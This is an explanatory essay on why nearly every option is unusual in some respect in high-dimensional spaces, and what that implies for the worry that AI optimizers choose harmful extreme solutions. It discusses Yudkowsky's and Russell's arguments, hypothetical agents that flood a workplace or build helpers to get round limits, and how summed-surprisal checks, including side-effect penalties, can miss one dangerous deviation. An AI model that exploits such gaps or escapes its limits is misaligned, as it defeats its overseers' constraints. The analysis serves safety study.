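# Why almost everything is unusual in some respect in high-dimensional spaces, and what this means for the worry about extreme AI solutions

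## The worry about extreme solutions and the step it leaves out

An optimizer is a process that compares possibilities and picks the one with the highest score. Many AI systems work this way at least in part. Writers on AI safety have long worried that a strong optimizer will pick solutions that are extreme in ways the score doesn't measure, and that some of these solutions will be harmful. But as a matter of geometry and probability, almost everything with many measurable properties is unusual in at least one of them, whether or not it has been optimized. Being extreme in some respect is therefore not enough to make a solution alarming. The argument for worry also needs a premise about which properties optimization changes and in which direction.

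### A factory plan

Suppose a company asks an AI system to draft 10,000 plans for a bottle factory and pick the one with the highest output, with no other instruction. The average plan produces 40,000 bottles a day, and the winner produces 51,500. The engineers find several things in the winning plan that nobody asked for. The furnace hall uses 270 cubic metres of cooling water a day, while most plans use about 200. The main corridor is barely wide enough for two people to pass. Two thirds of the work happens at night, and a storeroom holds eleven months of spare parts.

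An *option* is anything the system could choose. Each of the 10,000 plans is an option, and in other cases an option might be a design, an answer to a question or a whole state of the world. A *dimension* is one measurable respect in which options differ, such as water use or corridor width. Output is the only *scored* dimension here, because the company's objective depends on nothing else. Water use, corridor width, night work and spare parts are *unscored*.

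We can call 270 cubic metres unusual only by comparing it with the water use of other plans. The *base distribution* is the spread of options before any selection, here all 10,000 plans. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the values in that distribution scatter around their average. If water use follows a bell curve with an average of 200 cubic metres and a standard deviation of 30, then about 95 percent of plans use between 140 and 260, which is within two standard deviations of the average. The winning plan is outside that range, so it is *atypical* on water use if the cutoff is two standard deviations. The cutoff is a convention, and the same plan would not be atypical with a cutoff of three.

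*Selection* means choosing an option because it scores high. It is stronger when there are more options, *n*, to choose from, so the best of 10,000 plans reflects stronger selection than the best of ten. The winning plan's output is also atypical, but the company wanted that. The engineers have to decide how to interpret the plan's other unusual features.

### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, names and defines the worry in his Arbital encyclopedia entry *Edge instantiation*. Someone wants an outcome X and gives an agent a scoring function F that sounds as if it would rate X highly. Yudkowsky hypothesizes that most functions people might write down or teach have their maximum at an edge of the space of solutions, and that the highest-scoring solution looks to a human like a very unnatural case of X, or not like X at all.

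His first example comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Hibbard meant this to make people happy, and an AI could learn what a smile is from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would instead fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score depends on the number of smiles, not their size. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the plan with the most smiles also has extremely small faces.

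The second example is the sorcerer's apprentice. An agent has the task of filling a cauldron, and its owner expects it to pour in four buckets of water and stop. If the score rises with the amount of water, the agent prefers 4,000 buckets to four and floods the workplace. The owner might then forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, but the agent can build other agents to carry the water. The owner might also cap the score at 1 for a full cauldron and give 0 for anything else, but an agent that maximizes its *expected* score still gains by raising the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, for example by building helpers that keep refilling it. Yudkowsky takes such cases as signs that the problem is hard to fix with simple patches. These thought experiments illustrate the hypothesis but don't measure how often it holds.

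In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky states two assumptions that his argument depends on. The first is the orthogonality thesis, roughly the view that a very capable system can pursue almost any goal, so capability alone does not lead it to what people meant. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring option would be the best one, however odd it looked.

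### Russell's statement

In November 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, put a similar thought in terms of variables. He was responding to a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published on Edge.org. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) argued that fears of a machine takeover belong to a mythology much like a religion, and that they distract from practical problems such as who controls dangerous devices. In the extract from his response posted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, Russell worried about machines that make high-quality decisions, rather than machines that spontaneously become conscious. "Quality" here means success by a measure that a human designer wrote down and may have got wrong.

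The central passage, in Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), describes a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Russell's *n* is the number of variables, not the number of competing options. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In the bottle factory, *k* is one, and the remaining variables are everything about the plan except its output.

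Russell compared the result to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get what they ask for and not what they want. Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and this ruins his food. If the wish had spared his food and only turned his curtains an extreme shade of green, an unmentioned variable would still have gone to an extreme, but nobody would tell the story as a warning. It works as a warning because the neglected variable, his food, matters to him and changes for the worse. Russell's sentence about variables covers both points only in the condition that begins with "if".

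Russell has also described the danger without mentioning extremes. In another short piece for Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", and gave the well-known example of a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, wrote that the risk comes from very competent machines with objectives whose solutions people turn out not to like, and credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the same warning in 1960. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, saw very little chance that people could specify objectives for the real world completely and correctly. An incomplete objective leaves dimensions unscored, but saying what happens on those dimensions requires a separate claim, like the one in the 2014 passage.

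### An inference that proves too much

A reader who remembers from all this only that optimizers produce strange solutions may reason about the factory as follows:

1. The optimizer picks one option.
2. That option is extreme on some unscored dimension.
3. Extremity on an unscored dimension is alarming.
4. So the choice is alarming.

The trouble starts with step 2, which is true of the winning plan but also of nearly every other plan. Suppose a company director ignores the scores and picks a plan at random, with a mediocre output of 39,200 bottles. If the engineers study it as closely as the winner, they will find that its chimney is oddly short, or that its canteen seats three times the usual number of people. With a hundred unrelated dimensions, each following a bell curve, about 99 plans in 100 lie more than two standard deviations from the average on at least one. The director's plan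 would fail the test in step 3, and so would a plan that the engineers had carefully drawn up by hand.

A warning sign is useful only if it turns up more often in dangerous cases than in harmless ones, and harmless plans are extreme in some respect almost as often as dangerous ones. Suppose that one plan in ten is dangerous, that every dangerous plan is extreme in some respect, and that 99 percent of the harmless ones are too. An engineer who learns that a plan is extreme in some respect should then raise the probability of danger from 10 percent to about 10.1 percent. The engineer was almost certain to find something extreme, but the finding feels like evidence because it is specific, such as eleven months of spare parts.

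The inference is appealing because it shifts between "some dimension" and "a dimension that matters". If step 2 is about any dimension, it is almost automatically true, but step 3 is then far too sweeping, since it condemns nearly every option anyone could choose. If both steps are only about dimensions that affect people's safety, step 3 is reasonable, at least for extremes in the dangerous direction. But step 2 then needs a separate argument that the winning plan is extreme in one of those dimensions, because the number of dimensions alone doesn't show this.

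Yudkowsky does not make this mistake. He claims that the highest-scoring solution *systematically* lies at an edge. The Arbital entry explicitly sets aside the idea that many different things count as "smiles" and a random pick among them happened to surprise us. Because his claim is about the effect of selection, it needs its own argument.

### The premise that repairs it

Call a dimension *harm-relevant* if some of its reachable values would seriously harm people. In the factory, the rate of serious injuries is harm-relevant and the number of canteen seats presumably is not. A version of the argument that can tell dangerous choices from harmless ones goes like this:

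1. The optimizer picks an option because it scores high.
2. At least one of the dimensions that the score ignores is harm-relevant.
3. Selecting for the score shifts that dimension toward harmful values.
4. So the chosen option is more likely to be harmful on that dimension than an option drawn at random from the base distribution.

The faulty inference leaves out step 3, the *correlation premise*. This premise compares the winner with the director's random plan, and both are odd, so oddness alone cannot make it true. How much alarm the conclusion justifies depends on the size of the shift and on how far the harmful values lie from the ordinary ones. For example, a plan that raises the expected number of serious injuries from 2.0 to 2.01 a year satisfies step 3 but is not a catastrophe.

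The premise may be true or false for any particular dimension, and a list of the ways the winning plan is unusual doesn't settle which. Perhaps the high-output plans run their conveyor belts faster, and faster belts crush more hands. Selecting for output would then also select for injuries. Or perhaps every injury stops the line for half a day, so the plans with the highest output have few injuries. The engineers would have to check how injuries vary with output across all the plans, and especially among those with the highest output.

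The plans with the highest output need separate attention because "correlation" here means any statistical dependence, not only the linear kind that a correlation coefficient measures. Output and injuries might be unrelated across nearly all of the 10,000 plans, while the top ten all reach their output by skipping furnace maintenance. The coefficient across all the plans would be close to zero, but the top plan would still be dangerous. A relation that holds among the middling plans can also disappear among the best ones.

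The remedies in the Arbital entry each address one of these steps. One is to build an agent whose objective covers everything people care about, which would make step 2 false. Another is to limit how hard the agent optimizes, which weakens the selection in step 1. A third is to have the agent avoid large effects on anything people see as important, so that unscored dimensions stay roughly where they were and step 3 fails. Yudkowsky regards all three as hard. A limit on optimization, for instance, has to hold at every stage of the agent's reasoning, because a single stage that still maximizes something can bring back the extreme solution.

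In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth finds the same kind of gap in a more formal setting. He studies what happens when someone maximizes a proxy, a simplified measure that stands in for what they value, as when a school maximizes test scores in place of education. He quotes Russell's sentence for the intuition and then sets out an argument with two premises. The first is that maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. The second is that it is bad for all those features to be at their lowest. The argument concludes that maximizing the proxy is bad. The first premise follows from a theorem about neglected attributes, given certain assumptions about costs, but the second does not, and Neth points out that a proxy and the true value can sometimes reach their maximum together. So even a proof that optimization pushes the omitted features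 to an extreme would not show that the result is harmful.

Russell's claim is nonetheless much stronger than the faulty inference, which relies only on the near-certainty that the winning plan is extreme on at least one variable. Russell says that optimization *causes* the extremity, and that it "often" does so for the remaining variables in general. His claim therefore implies a prediction that could turn out to be false. If the company compared the winners of a thousand such contests with a thousand plans drawn at random, the winners should be more extreme on the unscored dimensions. If corridor widths had the same spread in both groups, then selecting for output would have had no effect on them, even if one winning plan had a very narrow corridor.

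The correlation premise does not follow from Russell's claim either, because an extreme can lie in either direction. Selection that made injuries unusually rare would fit his claim about unscored variables and would be welcome. The premise can also hold when nothing looks extreme. If selection for output raised the injury rate by half a standard deviation in every factory a large company built, each plan could look typical on injuries, but the company would still hurt many more people than if it had drawn its plans at random.

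## How many measurements it takes before almost everyone is unusual

A short calculation gives the chance that a plan drawn at random, like the director's, is unusual in at least one respect. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn option is atypical on any one dimension, and let *d* be the number of dimensions. The option is typical on a given dimension with probability 1 − p. If the dimensions are independent, meaning that the value on one gives no information about the others, these probabilities multiply, and the option is typical on all of them with probability (1 − p)^d. The chance that it is atypical on at least one is what remains:

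1 − (1 − p)^d

The expected number of atypical dimensions is simpler to find. Each dimension adds p on average, so the total is dp. Suppose the cutoff leaves 5 percent of options in the tails, which for a bell curve means 1.96 standard deviations from the average in either direction. The two formulas then give these values:

| Number of independent dimensions | Chance of being atypical on at least one | Expected number of atypical dimensions |
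|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 50 |

With 14 dimensions, an option is more likely than not to be atypical in at least one, and with 90 the chance is 99 percent. Statisticians correct for the same effect when they test many hypotheses at once. With 1,000 dimensions, about 95 percent of options are atypical in between 36 and 64 of them. An option with no atypical dimensions would turn up about five times in 10²³ draws, which makes it far rarer than an option with fifty. Even the typical set, the points whose improbability is close to the average, consists almost entirely of points that are atypical in at least one dimension.

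The blog post *Hyper-Normal* (2019) applies the calculation to people. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, 60 percent of people would be outliers on at least one of 20 traits. The post assumes that the traits are unrelated, which is often false for people.

### Why the largest deviation stays modest

An option can be almost certain to be unusual on some dimension without being *very* unusual on any of them. On a bell curve, the share of values more than *t* standard deviations from the average shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), so among d dimensions the expected number beyond t is roughly d × e^(−t²/2). The largest deviation should lie near the point where that number falls to one, which is t = √(2 ln d). This grows so slowly that doubling the largest deviation means going from a hundred dimensions to a hundred million.

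A short proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) turns this estimate into a firm upper limit. If M is the largest of d values X, each drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, then for any positive δ, e^(δM) is one of the d numbers e^(δX) and cannot exceed their sum. Each of those numbers averages e^(δ²/2), so the average of e^(δM) is at most d × e^(δ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average of M is at most (ln d)/δ + δ/2. This limit is smallest when δ = √(2 ln d), where it also equals √(2 ln d). The proof doesn't assume that the dimensions are independent, so the limit holds however they depend on each other.

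This limit covers only the highest value, but a plan can also be unusual by being very low on something. Including the negative of each value doubles the list, so the limit for deviations in both directions is √(2 ln 2d). *Notes on constants for maxima of Rademacher averages* (Chang, 2026) gives a lower limit of the same form for independent dimensions, about 0.96 × √(ln 2d), which holds for every d. With 1,000 independent dimensions, the average largest deviation is therefore between 2.6 and 3.9 standard deviations.

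Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin*, notes that the expected maximum of n independent bell-curve values appears to have no known closed formula for general n, but the median is easier to calculate. The chance that all d independent values stay within t standard deviations of the average is (2Φ(t) − 1)^d, where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t. Setting this to one half gives a median largest deviation of 1.8 standard deviations for ten dimensions, 2.7 for a hundred, 3.4 for a thousand and 5.0 for a million.

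So the size of an oddity can be informative even when having some oddity is expected. If a hundred measurements are independent and each follows a bell curve, only about six plans in a thousand will be more than four standard deviations from the average on any of them. If the engineers find a chimney seven standard deviations shorter than average, the number of things they measured doesn't explain it.

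The table above depends only on p, but these sizes also depend on the bell curve. Some quantities, such as losses from fires, have much heavier tails. If the chance of exceeding x falls only in proportion to 1/x², the largest of d values grows roughly in proportion to √d, so a hundredfold increase in dimensions makes it about ten times as large. Other quantities have hard limits. If values are spread evenly between two limits, none is more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average, so with a cutoff of two, no option is atypical on that dimension.

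### What correlation does to the calculation

Suppose the engineers record each plan's daily water use in a hundred different units. A plan is then atypical on all hundred dimensions or on none, so the chance of at least one atypical value falls to p, or 5 percent, which is the lowest it can be. Under any kind of dependence, the chance is at most dp, or 1 once dp reaches 1. It equals dp only if no plan is atypical on two dimensions at once. For example, if every plan puts the factory's only crane in one of 20 halls, with equal chances, any given hall has a crane in just 5 percent of plans, but every plan has a crane in one of them.

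The expected number of atypical dimensions is dp even when the dimensions are related, because averages add up either way. When water use is measured in a hundred different units, 95 plans in 100 have no atypical dimension and the other five have a hundred each, which still averages five per plan. Dependence only changes how the atypical values are distributed among the options.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Larger factories tend to use more water, more electricity and more staff. For a hundred bell-curve dimensions driven partly by one shared factor, so that every pair has the same correlation, the chance of being atypical on at least one works out as follows:

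| Correlation between each pair | Chance of being atypical on at least one of 100 | Independent dimensions that would give the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100 |
| 0.5 | about 78% | about 29 |
| 0.9 | about 22% | about 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

The chance of being unusual in some respect depends roughly on the *effective number* of dimensions, given in the last column. This number varies somewhat with the cutoff, so it isn't a fixed property of the data. Moderate correlation mostly means that it takes more dimensions before almost everyone is unusual. With 1,000 dimensions at a correlation of 0.5, the chance is again above 99.9 percent. Correlation also tends to make the largest deviation smaller. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks in networks, notes that independent bell-curve values asymptotically give the largest expected maximum.

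An option is therefore almost certain to be unusual in some respect only when the effective number of dimensions is large for the cutoff in use. With a 5 percent cutoff, a few dozen will do. At three standard deviations, it takes 257 independent bell-curve dimensions to reach even odds, and at four it takes about 11,000. The claim that almost every option is unusual also fails when the engineers look at only six or seven things, or when a single factor, such as the size of the factory, drives nearly everything they measure. A long list of measurements isn't enough on its own, because many of them may repeat each other.

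### Daniels and the average airman

Human bodies are a good test because their measurements are correlated. Tall people, for example, tend to have long arms and legs. In 1950 the US Air Force measured more than 4,000 of its flying personnel in over 130 ways. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used the results to warn designers against building for an average person. He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing, but expected cockpit measurements to give much the same result. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if it was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. He rounded the limits to whole centimetres, which made most bands slightly wider. For height, the band was 173.95 to 177.95 centimetres.

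Starting with 4,063 men, Daniels removed everyone outside the band for height, then everyone outside the band for chest circumference, and so on. He also reported how many of the original 4,063 fell within each band taken by itself. Multiplying those shares together gives the number of survivors to expect if the ten measurements were independent:

| Measurement added | Men remaining | Expected under independence |
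|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6.0 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.17 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Because the measurements were correlated, two men remained after nine steps, about 40 times as many as would be expected if the measurements had been independent. Of all the men, 31 percent had an average sleeve length, but among those already average in height and chest, the share was 47 percent. Of the men who also passed the sleeve step, 51 percent had an average crotch height, compared with 27 percent of the whole group.

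Even though the measurements were correlated, only two of the 4,063 men were near average on all nine. That is roughly the result you would expect from six independent measurements that each rule out about 70 percent of men, though the estimate is rough because it rests on two men. Daniels then checked a hundred measurements of one of the two, and found 62 of them in the middle 40 percent of the population, 29 below it and 9 above. If this man had been no more average than anyone else, about 40 of the hundred would have been in the middle. He was closer to average than most men, but he still fell outside a fairly generous band on 38 measurements.

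Seventy years later, *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the elimination on two newer surveys, both of which included women. It widened the band to 0.35 standard deviations because 0.3 covered only 20 to 25 percent of people on each measurement in the newer military data. Of 6,068 US military personnel, 1,605 passed on height, 91 were left after five measurements, and three, all men, passed all ten. Of 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe, one was left after nine measurements and none after ten.

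So Daniels's zero was partly an accident of his sample, and a larger one could well have included someone average on all ten measurements. The three military personnel who fell within all ten bands are also far more than we would expect if the measurements were independent. Even if each band had held 30 percent of the personnel, the expected number would have been 0.04. The ten measurements again had about the same effect as six independent ones. At the same rate of 0.049 percent, about 3.9 million of the world's 7.9 billion people would be average, not the 387.1 million that Pettys-Baker and colleagues suggest.

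These surveys show that hardly anybody is average in everything, which is a weaker claim than the one about factory plans. A man of 178.5 centimetres fails Daniels's test for height, but he is only half a standard deviation above the mean, which is not unusually tall. On a bell curve, about 76 percent of people miss a band of 0.3 standard deviations, while fewer than 5 percent are more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the ten measurements had been independent and followed bell curves, only 37 percent of the airmen would have been more than two standard deviations out on at least one of them. With bell curves, correlations between the measurements could only lower that figure. Counting the people who are extreme in something requires a cutoff in the tails.

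### Abnormal scores in healthy people

Clinical neuropsychologists use such cutoffs when they give a patient several tests of memory, attention and other abilities and compare each score with those of healthy people. Many treat a score below the 5th percentile as abnormally low, and by definition 5 percent of the comparison group scores that low on each test. High scores don't count as abnormal, so all of p lies in one tail. If a patient takes ten tests and falls below the cutoff on one, the clinician needs to know how often that happens to healthy people.

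Crawford, Garthwaite and Gault (2007), in *Estimating the percentage of the population with abnormally low scores*, answered this question by simulation. Their program generates imaginary people whose scores follow the correlations between the tests, and counts each person's abnormal scores. On the four index scores of a standard adult intelligence test (the Wechsler scale, third edition), 13.2 percent of the simulated people had at least one abnormal score, compared with 18.5 percent if the scores were independent. But 4.6 percent had two or more, compared with 1.4 percent under independence. The average is 0.2 abnormal scores per person in both cases, but the correlations concentrate them in fewer people, as with the hundred units of water use.

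Results from real people fit this pattern. In 2004 Heaton and colleagues reported on 1,189 neurologically normal adults who had taken at least 25 tests. Of these, 87 percent had at least one score more than one standard deviation below the mean, and 28 percent had at least one more than two below. With 25 independent tests, the figures would have been 99 and 44 percent. By the stricter standard, most of these adults had no extreme score. It would take more tests, less overlap between them or a looser cutoff for almost everyone to have one.

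Isolated low scores are common even when the tests cover a single ability. *Cognitive Impairment in Late-Life Depression* reports that, on one battery, 17.6 percent of healthy older people had at least one memory score at or below the 5th percentile, and 16.5 percent had at least one score that low on the tests of executive function, which covers planning and self-control. A clinician who took one such score as proof of impairment would misdiagnose about one healthy person in six on either group of tests.

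Some healthy people are much more likely than others to have a low score, because general ability affects all the tests. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* (2021) reports scores on five tests for adults with no known disorder, using a much looser cutoff at the 16th percentile. Of those with 12 years of education, 49.2 percent had at least one low score, compared with 19.2 percent of people who did very well on separate tests of vocabulary and reading. The paper cites a 2009 review by Binder, Iverson and Brooks, among other work, for the finding that most healthy adults get at least one low score if they take enough tests.

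*Examining Test-Retest Reliability and Reliable Change for Cognition Endpoints* compares patients two weeks after a mild traumatic brain injury with two control groups. On a combined battery of cognitive tests, 41.1 percent of the 124 patients had at least one score at or below the 5th percentile, as did 39.7 percent of community controls and 32.8 percent of a control group of 67 trauma patients. The rate among community controls is about what ten independent tests would produce. The brain-injured patients may have differed so little from the controls partly because many of their injuries had little lasting effect. Still, if a clinician thought there was a 10 percent chance that someone belonged to the brain-injured group rather than the community controls, learning that the person had at least one low score should raise that to only about 10.3 percent.

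## What a typical point looks like, and what overall typicality hides

We can judge how strange a plan is by counting its unusual features, or by comparing how improbable the whole plan is, across all its dimensions, with how improbable plans usually are. The second method avoids treating every minor oddity, such as a short chimney, as significant, but it can miss a very dangerous value in a single dimension.

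### Surprisal and the typical set

The *surprisal* of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p. An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and rarer outcomes have higher surprisals. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so an outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprisals add.

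If a bent coin lands heads with probability 3/4, each head has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and each tail has a surprisal of 2 bits. The average per toss, called the *entropy*, is 0.811 bits, so the average total for 100 tosses is 81.1 bits.

If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 847 billion times the probability of any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. But there is only one all-heads sequence, and there are 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads, so a run has exactly 75 heads about 9 percent of the time. About 95 percent of runs have between 67 and 83 heads. The all-heads sequence is atypical because its surprisal, 41.5 bits, is much lower than a run of this coin normally has.

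The *typical set* consists of the sequences whose surprisal per toss is close to the entropy H. For N tosses and a chosen margin ε, a sequence belongs to it if

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

The surprisal per toss is an average of many independent values, so it settles near H as N grows. However small the margin, the typical set ends up with nearly all the probability, although it contains only a tiny share of the possible sequences. For 1,000 tosses of the bent coin, the set contains very roughly 2⁸¹¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. The definition applies to sequences, but *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar data, notes that it extends naturally to a single point with many dimensions.

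### The thin shell

Suppose a point has d independent dimensions, each following a bell curve (a Gaussian or normal distribution) with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Continuous values have a probability density instead of a probability, but surprisal works in much the same way. With natural logarithms, it is

(d/2) ln 2π + ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

The first term is the same for every point. The sum in brackets is the squared distance from the mean, often written ‖x‖². Each square averages 1, so the sum averages d, and a point of average surprisal is √d from the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the condition for belonging to the typical set as ½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around the mean.

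The shell is thin because the distance from the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.7, however many dimensions there are. With 1,000 dimensions, about 95 percent of points lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the mean.

Hardly any points are near the mean, even though the density is highest there, because there is so little room near the centre. The space available at distance r grows in proportion to r^(d−1), while the density falls in proportion to e^(−r²/2), and their product peaks at r = √(d − 1). With 1,000 dimensions, the chance that a point lies within √d/2 of the mean is below 10⁻¹³⁸. A plan that was exactly average in everything would be like the all-heads sequence. Its surprisal would be 500 below the average, when the standard deviation is about 22. None of Daniels's 4,063 airmen was near average on all ten measurements, even though these were correlated, and the effect is far stronger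 with a thousand independent ones.

Correlations between dimensions stretch the shell in some directions and squeeze it in others. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for this by measuring a point's distance from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. For bell-curve data, nearly all points again lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about √d.

Typical points also have a predictable number of extreme coordinates. With 1,000 dimensions, about 45 coordinates lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and the probability that none do is about 6 × 10⁻²¹.

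A point can lie in the shell without showing this pattern. If its coordinates are all 1 or −1, it is at a distance of √d, in the middle of the shell, but none of them is extreme. Almost no random point looks like this, yet its total surprisal is about the same as an ordinary point's.

### Political values

Vowels (2023), in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, looked for the same geometry in survey data. A Dutch panel had answered questions in 2007 and 2008 on topics such as confidence in science and satisfaction with healthcare, the economy and democracy. Vowels kept 58 variables for 6,811 respondents and rescaled each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each number of dimensions D from 3 to 58, Vowels picked D variables at random 1,000 times and calculated the respondents' average distance from the mean. This distance was slightly below √D for every D, even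 though many of the variables were correlated and some were far from bell-shaped.

The closeness to √D is weaker evidence than it looks. Once every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the average *squared* distance equals D for any data. The average distance can't exceed √D, and it falls further short when the distances vary more. With 58 variables, a shortfall of just 0.2 would mean that the distances had a standard deviation of 1.7, more than twice that of independent bell curves. Vowels found that the distances varied widely, and attributed this to correlations between the variables and the shapes of their distributions. The respondents therefore formed a thicker shell than the theory predicts for independent variables. Vowels also filled in missing answers with the average, which moves people who skipped questions towards the centre.

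Vowels concludes that outlier detection methods should flag points that are too close to the mean as well as those too far away. In a simulation with 1,400 points in 20 dimensions, Vowels placed 15 points very near the mean. A test of typicality flagged all 15, while a standard test based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged none. But being flagged doesn't show whether a point is good or bad. Vowels gives the example of a manufacturer who wants a prototype that is average with respect to every possible blemish, which would make it a statistical outlier.

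### How a large deviation can hide

Suppose the engineers record 10,000 independent measurements of each factory plan. In one plan, the pressure in a gas line is 16 standard deviations above average, and everything else is ordinary. They might hope to find the problem by calculating the plan's total surprisal.

A value z on one dimension adds z²/2 to the total, so the gas line adds 128. The total also varies from plan to plan for harmless reasons. Each squared coordinate has a variance of 2, so half the sum of d squares has a standard deviation, or *spread*, of √(d/2). With 10,000 dimensions the spread is 70.7, so the gas line adds only 1.8 spreads. If the other measurements add up to their usual total, the plan is within two spreads of the average and counts as typical by this test.

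A single deviation adds two spreads when z²/2 = 2√(d/2), which gives z = 2(d/2)^(1/4). The last column of this table shows the median largest deviation that chance alone produces:

| Number of dimensions | Spread of total surprisal | Single deviation that adds two spreads | Largest deviation from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 70.7 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
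| 1,000,000 | 707 | 53.2 | 5.0 |

As the number of dimensions increases, the largest deviation that can go unnoticed in the total grows much faster than the largest deviation that occurs naturally. About one plan in 10⁵³ would, by chance, have a value as extreme as the gas line's on at least one of its 10,000 dimensions.

Because the other measurements also vary, the total would sometimes be unusual enough to reveal the problem. If the engineers flagged every plan whose total was more than two standard deviations from the average, they would catch about 42 percent of plans with a deviation of 16 on one dimension, but only about 10 percent of those with a deviation of 10. They would also wrongly flag about 5 percent of ordinary plans. If they instead checked each measurement separately against a cutoff of five standard deviations, they would catch both kinds of plan every time and wrongly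 flag about 0.6 percent of ordinary plans.

Total surprisal is better at detecting small deviations on many dimensions at once. A plan that is two standard deviations out on each of 100 dimensions exceeds the average total by 150, or 21 standard deviations of that total, although none of its values would attract attention alone. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) also point out in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* that if something deviates in every attribute, additional dimensions make it easier to detect.

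So we can't conclude that a plan is dangerous because it has an extreme value somewhere, or that it is safe because its total is typical. The gas line could kill people even if the plan is typical overall. The same arithmetic applies to any safeguard that adds up how unusual a plan is across all its dimensions, including some penalties on an AI's side effects.

### False alarms and drowned outliers

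Researchers who search data for fraud, faults or errors deal with both problems. They often have hundreds of measurements for each object and no list of which ones matter.

One approach is to search small groups of dimensions, called *subspaces*, for one in which an object stands out. With 100 dimensions there are 4,950 pairs. If a test flags one ordinary object in a thousand on each pair, an ordinary object receives about five flags on average from the pairs alone. There are 161,700 groups of three, and about 10³⁰ groups of all sizes. Given enough subspaces, a search will find one in which any chosen object appears to be an outlier, a problem Zimek and colleagues call data-snooping bias.

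Data also become sparse in high dimensions. If a researcher divides each of 100 dimensions into ten ranges, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of ranges. Almost every combination is empty, and almost every object is the only one in its combination. So a plan is not unusual just because no other plan has the same combination of features.

The opposite approach, combining all the dimensions into one overall distance, can hide a real fault. The book chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* gives the example of an airframe that goes through thousands of tests. Most results are normal apart from small random variations, but a few show a fault. In an overall distance, the many small variations add up and hide those few results. With 100 dimensions, for instance, being two standard deviations out on five of them raises an object's total surprisal by only about one standard deviation. The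 relevant tests also differ from one airframe to another, so an inspector cannot find the right handful once and use it for every aircraft.

Checking every measurement separately doesn't fully solve this either, because a case can be unusual only in its combination of measurements. In another of the chapter's examples, a data set contains many 20-year-olds and a modest number of people with severe Alzheimer's disease. A 20-year-old with Alzheimer's would be extraordinary, but neither the age nor the diagnosis is rare in these data, so a researcher checking each one separately would have no reason to examine the pair. The chapter therefore recommends combining results from many subspaces instead of trusting one. This helps with computation and reliability, but nobody can search every combination, and a wider search produces more false alarms.

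### Flagging inputs unlike the training data

The same difficulty arises in *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of recognizing when an AI model has received an input unlike anything in its training data. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples similar to their training data, seem suited to this task because many of them can also assign a probability density to any input. The obvious rule is to flag inputs to which the model assigns a low density.

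The rule fails for generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. These models give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they learned from. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, a completely black image had the highest density of any input tested, although the model never produces one. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that these inputs resembled the all-heads sequence. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, like that of the photographs, an input can have a high density and still lie outside the typical set.

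Their test compares the average surprisal of a batch of inputs with the average over the training data, and flags the batch if the two differ greatly in either direction. They set the threshold so that only about 1 percent of batches of familiar images held out from training exceeded it. With a model called Glow, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1 percent of batches of familiar photographs.

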